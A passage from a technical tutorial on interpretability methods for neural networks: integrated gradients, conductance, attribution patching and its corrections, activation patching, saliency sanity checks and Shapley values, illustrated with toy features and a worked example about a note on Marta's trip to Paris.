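For the toy features, the line runs from (0,0) to (1,1), so both mentions equal $\alpha$. Feature A's slope with respect to each mention is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so each mention gets 0.5. Feature B's slope with respect to each mention is $1 - 2\alpha$, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so each mention gets 0.

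| Feature's value on the note compared with the baseline (0,0) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change, per mention | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, per mention | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| True difference, one mention replaced | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| True difference, both replaced | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients correct the result for A but make B look like the constant C, because both totals are 0. The slopes at individual points on the path still differ, since B's change sign and C's are always 0, but an experimenter who keeps only the total loses this information.

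Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and steep curves need many. In the saturation example, taking the slope at the end of each step gives a sum of 0.77 with ten steps and 0.97 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues typically used 20 to 300 evaluations.

The result also depends on the path. If the path brings in the first mention completely before it starts on the second, A's first mention gets 1 and its second gets 0, while B's mentions get +1 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles and equal values. This is a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't make the intermediate inputs realistic. The point halfway between the encodings of "Paris" and "the city" doesn't represent any word, and the model may respond to it in ways it wouldn't respond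 to any text.

The baseline matters at least as much. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, any input that equals its baseline scores 0. With an all-black baseline image, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the feature detects dark spots. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many failures of attribution methods to such choices and ask researchers to report the baseline and path along with the scores. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

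### Following influence through a feature

So far $f$ has been the feature, and the scores describe only the link from input to feature. Putting an output logit in its place gives scores for the whole route from input to output, with no mention of any feature. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, separated out the share that passes through one internal unit $y$, which they call its conductance:

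$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the output, $\partial y/\partial x_i$ is the effect of the input on the unit, and $\partial F/\partial y$ is the effect of the unit on the output. If the input never affects the unit, or the unit never affects the output, the corresponding derivative is 0 and so is the conductance. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

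The output on Marta's note is $F = A \times C$. As the note changes from the baseline to its actual wording, A rises from 0 to 1 and C stays at 1, so A has a conductance of 1 and C has a conductance of 0. Gradient times activation, a common shortcut, gives both features a score of 1. C's score matches the drop in F when C is set to zero, but it is not evidence that C responds to the note. Low conductance can also be ambiguous. It could mean that the input barely affects the feature, that the feature barely affects the output, or that positive and negative effects cancelled along the path from the baseline.

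The formula looks expensive, with one derivative for every pair of input and unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs collapses. One can step along the input path, record the unit's activation $y^{(k)}$ at each of $n$ points, and compute

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\big(y^{(k)} - y^{(k-1)}\big).$$

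Other researchers have since used the name "integrated gradients" for different calculations on internal units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set them side by side:

| Version | What moves along the path | How the scores add up |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The whole input, and every unit with it | Each slope times the unit's change in that step |
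| Integration over inputs | The whole input, and every unit with it | Average slope times the unit's total change |
| Integration over activations | Only the unit; the input stays as it is | Average slope times the unit's total change |

The version that integrates over inputs is close to conductance if the unit changes at a steady rate along the path. Otherwise the two can differ a lot. For $F = \min(1, 2A)$, conductance gives A the correct total of 1, while averaging the slopes gives 0.5. A and F stop changing early on the path, so the average includes the flat part that follows.

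When integrating over a single unit's activation, the exact integral equals the change in output from replacing that activation with its baseline value. This amounts to ablating one unit, so it also misses dependence when units are redundant. If two copies of A feed an output $F = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, this method gives each copy a score of 0, whereas conductance gives each 0.5. The score also depends on the activation baseline. In $F = A \times C$, sweeping C from 0 to 1 gives it a score of 1, but sweeping from its value on the baseline note, which is also 1, gives 0.

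Dhamdhere and colleagues found that conductance and gradient times activation each did better at a different task. They tested both on an image classifier's filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to one pattern across the picture. On 100 images, they removed high-conductance filters one at a time and compared the drop in the top label's score with several predictions. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop, conductance 0.79 and activation alone 0.07. They argue that removing one filter at a time favours measures based on a local slope. When they used each measure to choose five filters for telling five kinds of object apart, conductance led to 69% accuracy and gradient times activation to 57%.

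### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the link from feature to output often treat activation patching as the reference measurement. Attribution patching estimates its result for all components together. If a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the other, then the estimated change in the output score $y$ is

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}.$$

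This is the first-order term of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a point. The method needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared these estimates with real patching in a small model that completes code documentation. The two agreed only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$, where 1 is perfect), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, the estimates ranked connections well enough that keeping the highest-ranked ones recovered known circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) at least as well as a much slower search. The paper also warns against scoring the output by its distance from the intact model's output. That distance is at its minimum, zero, before any change, so its gradient is zero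 for every component.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the estimate can miss an important component. One involves softmax, the function that computes attention weights. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if changing the component would have a large effect. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the changed component and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all components takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

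The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −0.99 and the estimated total shrinks to 0.01. The remedy is to run the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the results. Blocking a layer breaks the cancellation, so important components no longer get estimates near zero.

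### The rest of the network as a source of error

These remedies deal with particular trouble spots. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error in general. With $\delta = a' - a$, the next term of the Taylor series gives

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the output score. The Hessian describes how the slope itself changes as the activation moves.

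Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mostly from the later layers' response to the patch, rather than from local curvature in the patched component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. In three models, the curvature of the full path to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

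They propose a reliability score that compares the missing term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The AUC, the chance that the score ranks a bad estimate above a good one, was 0.70.

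The same quantity can also correct the estimate. Adding $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ takes one more backward pass, because software can compute the product $H\delta$ without building $H$. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the distance into several steps and correct each one. In the saturation example, moving from $x = 1$ to $x = 0$ changes $f$ by −0.993. Attribution patching gives −0.034, one corrected step gives −0.118, and five corrected steps give −0.867. The reliability score there is 2.5, which would have flagged the problem. On toy feature A, the slope and the curvature are both 0 at (1,1), so a single correction doesn't change the estimate.

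Zhang and Wang measured the mean error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence, such as the one about Mary and John, with the right name.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
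| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on some tasks, but in Pythia-410M the activations moved so far that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, the estimates were still poor after the correction, which matters for anyone tracing where a model's factual answers come from.

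Such errors can change which components appear important. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged it as needing correction, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On this task, correcting only flagged components gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

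*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) uses patterns in the errors to correct the estimates. Within one prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, and a given component's error tends to keep its sign from prompt to prompt. The method actually patches a small sample of components, finds the median error and shifts the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17–26% less error than using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75–79%, but that figure does not apply to a component's effect on any single answer.

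### Inputs that redirect attention

A different approach changes the backward pass itself. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = (a' - a)^\top \rho.$$

RelP computes $\rho$ by treating several parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, including the LayerNorm scaling factor, the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function and the attention weights. The remaining computation is much closer to linear. On 100 pairs of name prompts, attribution patching for MLP layers in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. The improvement for attention layers was smaller. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of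 the model's ability to choose between singular and plural verbs. The method needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

Holding attention weights constant has a serious drawback for measuring input dependence. An attention head's output is a weighted sum, $o = \sum_k s_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is the information at position $k$ and $s_k$ is the weight on it. A small change in the input can alter either factor:

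$$do = \sum_k s_k\,dv_k + \sum_k v_k\,ds_k.$$

Treating the attention weights as constants deletes the second sum, so the estimated effect is zero for any input that acts only by changing those weights. Suppose a note says that Marta is staying in Paris and Tomas in Lyon, and the question is where Marta is staying. A head gives a weight of 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". Replacing "Marta" with "Tomas" in the question reverses the weights. If $v$ is 1 for Paris and 0 for Lyon, the head's weighted sum of $v$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1, entirely because the weights changed. With constant weights, the estimated effect of the name through this head is 0. A feature that depends on which person the question names would appear to depend only on the city names.

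Using the true gradient does not always help, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, proved. Let $u_j$ be the raw attention score that softmax turns into the weight $s_j$, and let $g_j$ be the effect of that weight on the output. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial u_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

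If attention is split between the two mentions of Paris in Marta's original note, and both carry the same information, then $g_1 = g_2$ and the gradient for each score is 0, because lowering one score only shifts attention to the other mention. This is the same redundancy as in feature A, but inside an attention layer, and removing one score at a time would fail for the same reason.

Edin and colleagues respond by flattening the attention weights during the backward pass. Positions with different content then enter the sum, and the differences no longer vanish. They also correct for double counting when a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. With $x = 3$, the product $4x \times 5x$ is 180, but gradient times input gives 360, so they halve it. Their method found circuits more accurately than earlier ones on a standard benchmark. But Zhang and Wang found it significantly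 worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they scored single components. These results are compatible because the method approximates the effect of changing several components together, while Zhang and Wang changed one at a time.

### Saliency maps and random weights

Gradient scores for images are usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. A map can look convincing even if it doesn't reflect what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

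Plain gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation between the original and randomised signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the picture's outline stays visible in the map whatever the weights are.

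Later work narrowed the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the original result depended partly on the images and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to name and differed from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

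The two-object design also suggests a better check for feature scores, because the experimenter knows which part of the image should matter. Nobody knows the correct map for ordinary images. A method can respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

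## What does swapping in a different input show?

A counterfactual swap replaces part of the input with a meaningful alternative, so the experimenter does not have to decide what counts as absence. If "Rome" replaces "Paris" in both sentences of Marta's note, the note stays as fluent and nearly the same length, and it still contains an answer to the question. Two inputs that differ in only one fact are called a minimal pair.

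A swap tests the direction of a change as well as its size. Replacing "Paris" with "the city" should weaken a grounded feature, but it might also weaken a feature that merely responds to specific wording. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should weaken the "mentions Paris" feature, strengthen a "mentions Rome" feature, and change the answer to "Rome". If the answer changes to "Berlin" instead, it depends on the note but does not match it.

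Different pairs separate properties that usually occur together. Suppose one feature tracks mentions of Paris and another tracks whether Marta is staying there:

| Change to the note | "Mentions Paris" should | "Marta is staying in Paris" should |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" becomes "Rome" in both places | Fall | Fall |
| "Has booked" becomes "has cancelled" | Stay the same | Fall |
| "Friday" becomes "Monday" | Stay the same | Stay the same |

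The second pair distinguishes the word from the fact, and the third is a control. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives similar variations on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with an Italian version shows where the model represents the language, and comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark.

The comparison cannot detect anything the two prompts share. A feature that represents "the answer is a city" has the same value on the Paris and Rome notes, so swapping them will not reveal it, even if the model cannot answer without it.

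### Tracing the effect through a feature

Recording a feature's activation on both notes tests the link from input to feature. To test the link from feature to output as well, researchers use activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Paris note and record the output score.
2. Run it on the Rome note, record the score and save the feature's activation.
3. Run it on the Paris note again, but overwrite the feature's activation with the saved one and let the later layers respond.

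Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat swapping the input as a case of causal mediation, tracing an effect through an intermediate step. Their medical example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has both a direct effect and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a network, the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a feature.

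Let $y(x, m)$ be the output score when the input is $x$ and the experimenter forces the feature to the value $m$, and let $m(x)$ be the value that the feature takes on $x$ without interference. Swapping $x$ for $x'$ then has three effects:

$$\text{Total} = y(x', m(x')) - y(x, m(x))$$
$$\text{Direct} = y(x', m(x)) - y(x, m(x))$$
$$\text{Indirect} = y(x, m(x')) - y(x, m(x))$$

The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the feature keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same and only the feature changes. The direct effect here includes every route from input to output that bypasses the feature, so the term is broader than in research on self-repair.

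Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measure the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The total effect averaged 112 over their sentences about professions in GPT-2 small but only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so this dependence on the input came from training. On another set of sentences, they patched attention heads in the trained GPT-2 small, and 10 of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of patching them all.

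### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model gets one of the two notes as input and has to output the city where Marta is staying. The output score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The scores in this table are invented.

| | Feature value from the Paris run | Feature value from the Rome run |
|---|---|---|
| Paris note | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Rome note | −2.3 | −3.0 |

Swapping the notes changes the score from 4.0 to −3.0, a total effect of −7.0. Patching the feature's Rome value into the Paris run lowers the score to 2.6, an indirect effect of −1.4. The feature accounts for (4.0 − 2.6)/7.0 = 20% of the total effect. The patched score is still positive, so "Paris" is still the model's more likely answer.

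An indirect effect requires the feature to take different values on the two notes and the output to respond to that difference. If the patched score had stayed at 4.0, the experimenter could check the recorded activations to see whether the feature had changed.

The remaining cell gives the direct effect. With the Rome note and the feature held at its Paris value, the score is −2.3, so the direct effect is −6.3. The direct and indirect effects add up to −7.7, not the total effect of −7.0, because the feature has more influence when the model is reading the Paris note. Putting the Paris value into the Rome run raises the score by only 0.7, or 10% of the total, so any statement that a feature carries 20% of an effect should specify the direction of the patch. In Vig and colleagues' experiments, the total was close to the sum of the two effects, which they call surprising for a nonlinear model.

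### What each direction can miss

Heimersheim and Nanda call the patch from the swapped run into the original run *noising*, and the reverse *denoising*. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the original answer, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The results differ when an output combines two features:

| The answer requires | Noising one feature | Denoising one feature |
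|---|---|---|
| Both features | Breaks the answer | Does not restore it |
| Either feature | Does not break the answer | Restores it |

Their example is a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the other prompt is random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron needs both.

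*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, states that if a patch from the run with the behaviour leaves the other run's output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The Nobel circuit is a counterexample, because patching the head doesn't change the output even though the head carries the word "Nobel".

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods based on counterfactual swaps systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the result. For example, replacing one mention of Paris with "Rome" leaves toy feature A at 1. Restoring one mention of Paris in the Rome note raises A from 0 to 1. Single swaps in both directions can therefore distinguish A from the constant feature C, which removing one mention at a time could not do. However, each of these swaps produces a note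 that names two cities, and a real model may react to the contradiction.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also warns that when A affects B and B affects C, A need not affect C. Suppose swapping the notes lowers a feature from 5 to 4, but the output changes only if the feature drops below 1. The input affects the feature, and the feature can affect the output, but this swap does not change the output through the feature.

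Patching several components together can reveal effects that single patches miss, but it makes it harder to tell which component is responsible. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The largest joint effect was 1.75 times the largest sum of five single-layer effects. They recommend patching single layers first and treating any joint result as an effect of the whole group.

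### When the pair changes more than the fact

Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes more than gender because it also removes the profession. A feature that responds to professions could therefore contribute to the measured effect without tracking gender. Similarly, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes the country as well as the city. If a feature's activation changes with that swap but not when "Lyon" replaces "Paris", the feature may represent France.

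The words the experimenter swaps also determine which components appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 small on the name task, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified three main heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected only one of the three. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three. The swaps test different things, because the first changes which name is repeated and the second changes the names themselves.

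Adding random noise is an alternative to writing pairs by hand, but it can disrupt the mechanism under study. On ordinary name sentences, the copying heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they shifted their attention to the new right answer. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads recovered all of the lost score after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps wherever suitable replacement words exist.

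### The choice of score

A patch can look important under one score and negligible under another. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the swap had already reduced the original answer's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They missed a head known to work against the right answer when they measured probability, but detected it when they measured the logit difference.

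Both papers favor the logit difference because it ignores components that raise both answers equally. But it is less reliable for testing direction, because a patch that merely damages the model tends to make all answers more alike, which also shrinks the difference. In the invented example, the drop from 4.0 to 2.6 could come entirely from a lower logit for "Paris", with no increase for "Rome". That would be poor evidence that the feature carried information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers and using several scores.

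### Patches that create a new pathway

Activation patching becomes less reliable when researchers search for a direction that makes the patch succeed. Such a search can find a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, which together look like a working feature. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

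The first unit is disconnected because the output does not depend on it, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and only the third carries the signal. Suppose the experimenter patches from the input 5 into the input 1, along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input, but the third unit has not changed, and the second is now 2, a value that no input produces.

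To detect such cases in a real model, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and patch again. In one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, they had found a direction that seemed to carry the order of two names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once that part was removed. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along this one reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% without the part that cannot directly affect the name-copying heads. The residual stream is a better place to look because information from earlier layers at that position cannot bypass it.

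Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that in the three-unit network, even the unit that carries the signal fails the removal test. Patching that unit from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but removing the unreadable part of its direction reduces the output to 1.8. A correct explanation can therefore fail the test. They also object that the 46.7% figure corresponds to a changed answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues defend their score by arguing that several components often share a task, so three such contributions together could change the answer.

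The two groups disagree less about where GPT-2 carries the information. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern, with patches in the residual stream producing the predicted answer about 70% of the time and patches in the MLP layer about 4%. Patching the whole MLP layer does not weaken the right answer, so the layer makes no net contribution to passing on the order of the names in ordinary runs. A successful patch along a learned direction is therefore weak evidence unless patching the whole component has a similar effect.

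Wu and colleagues also recommend testing a learned direction on pairs not used to find it. They criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, for instance to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction fitted to one pair may produce only that pair's answer.

### Stability across samples

A feature's share of an effect can vary considerably from one pair to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact indirect effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, one pair at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across pairs was about half the mean. If the invented 20% were an average with the same relative spread, the range within one standard deviation would be 10% to 30%. Gradient estimates of these effects varied even more, with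 a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

This variation affects which components a circuit includes. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, used gradient estimates to find the important connections, and compared the resulting lists. The average overlap between lists (connections on both divided by connections on either) was 0.56, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. They suggest an overlap of 0.8 under at least 100 resamplings as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and advise researchers to vary the counterfactual and report how the circuit changes.

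Some of the instability comes from mixing different kinds of prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends analysing each template separately. The paper's estimation method, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits than a standard gradient method across random subsets of 1,000 examples, and the circuits were no less faithful to the model.

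Different sets of components can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency gave different circuits. They studied connections between whole components, so individual features inside them may still respond differently to rare and common tokens.

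## What do Shapley values add, and what can they hide?

Changing several parts of an input together can reveal an effect that no single change shows, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the effect among the parts. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in work on game theory, as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Researchers apply it to a model by treating the parts of the input as the team's members and the model's response as the earnings.

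Let $N$ be the set of $d$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be a feature's activation when only the parts in $S$ are present and the rest have their baseline values. Starting from the baseline, an experimenter adds the parts one at a time and records how much the activation changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

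The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

Marta's note mentions Paris twice, so there are two orders in which the mentions can be added. In either order, the first mention added raises toy feature A from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each mention averages 0.5. Removing one mention at a time gave 0. For feature B, the first mention added raises the activation from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Each mention contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both average 0, even though removing either one changes B by 1. Both mentions also get 0 for feature C, which is constant. Integrated gradients produced the same scores.

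Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four properties of the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the total change from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two parts that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Dummy: a part that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if one quantity is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

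Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. For B, efficiency and symmetry alone imply that both mentions score 0, because the total change is 0 and the two mentions are interchangeable. By the dummy property, a part that never matters scores 0, but a part that sometimes matters can also score 0.

Efficiency also requires a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a constant function like C. If the scores had to add up to the activation itself, they would total 1 for C, even though neither mention affects it.

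### Crediting words and crediting features

Shapley values can measure how the input affects a feature or how features affect the output. For the first use, the team consists of words and $v$ is the feature's activation; for the second, the team consists of features and $v$ is an output logit. Papers on Shapley values often call the inputs themselves "features", which makes the two uses easy to confuse.

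Suppose the output on Marta's note is $F = A \times C$, where A and C are both 1. If the baseline sets both features to zero, neither can raise the output without the other, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. C gets half the credit even though its value doesn't depend on the note. If the baseline instead uses the features' values on the neutral note, where A is 0 and C is 1, A gets 1 and C gets 0.

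*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) scores SAE features for their importance to the output, then uses the chain rule to pass those scores back to the input tokens. The final token scores combine the input-to-feature and feature-to-output links, so a low score could come from a weak connection at either step.

### Estimating the average from a sample

An exact calculation requires the model's response to all $2^d$ subsets, which is rarely practical, so the usual approach is to average over random orders. Each order takes $d + 1$ runs and gives one contribution for every part, and the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. On feature B, where a mention contributes either +1 or −1, 100 random orders leave a standard error of 0.1. One order is enough for a part that always contributes the same amount, so sampling is least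 accurate where the parts interact most.

Another shortcut is to run the model on random subsets of features and fit a simple formula to the results. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) did this for the link from feature to output in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features in one layer, which have 65,536 possible subsets, and ran the model on 384 of them. They fitted the formula to 256 of those subsets and tested it on the other 128.

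Across 18 combinations of model and task, a formula that only added up separate feature effects ranked unseen subsets of features with an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the real outputs. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996. Pair terms helped more when SAE features were combined to steer a model on difficult exam questions, raising the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Because the method keeps each feature with probability one half, its separate effects estimate the Banzhaf value, a close relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset equal weight.

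### Recovering what the average cancels

For two parts, the *interaction* is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that a part's Shapley value is the effect it has alone, plus half of each pair interaction it belongs to, plus a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. The toy features have the following Shapley values.

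| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one mention added to the baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction between the mentions | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each mention | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

B's Shapley value of 0 is 1 minus half of 2. Reporting the interaction alongside the Shapley value therefore distinguishes B from C. It also distinguishes A from the feature $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which also gives each mention a Shapley value of 0.5 but has an interaction of 0 because the mentions add up and do not duplicate each other.

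With more than two parts, researchers disagree about how to divide the larger interactions. An index that Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999 compares one part's Shapley value when another part is always present with its value when the other is always absent. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that this index lacks efficiency, meaning its scores don't add up to the total change, because the Shapley values of the single parts already do. For A, the scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1 add up to 0, but the total change is 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines scores that do add up to the total. When only single parts and pairs are scored, A's mentions get 1 each and the pair gets −1, while B's mentions get 1 each and the pair gets −2.

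The computation grows quickly, since 20 sentences have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Ma and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs less computation, the share of the variation across subsets that separate effects cannot explain. It is 1/3 for A and 1 for B, where separate effects explain nothing. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, an open language model, the median share was 2.2% for SAE features and 12.0% when Ma and colleagues rotated the same features into random combinations. This suggests that SAE directions are comparatively easy to credit one at a time.

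### What "absent" means

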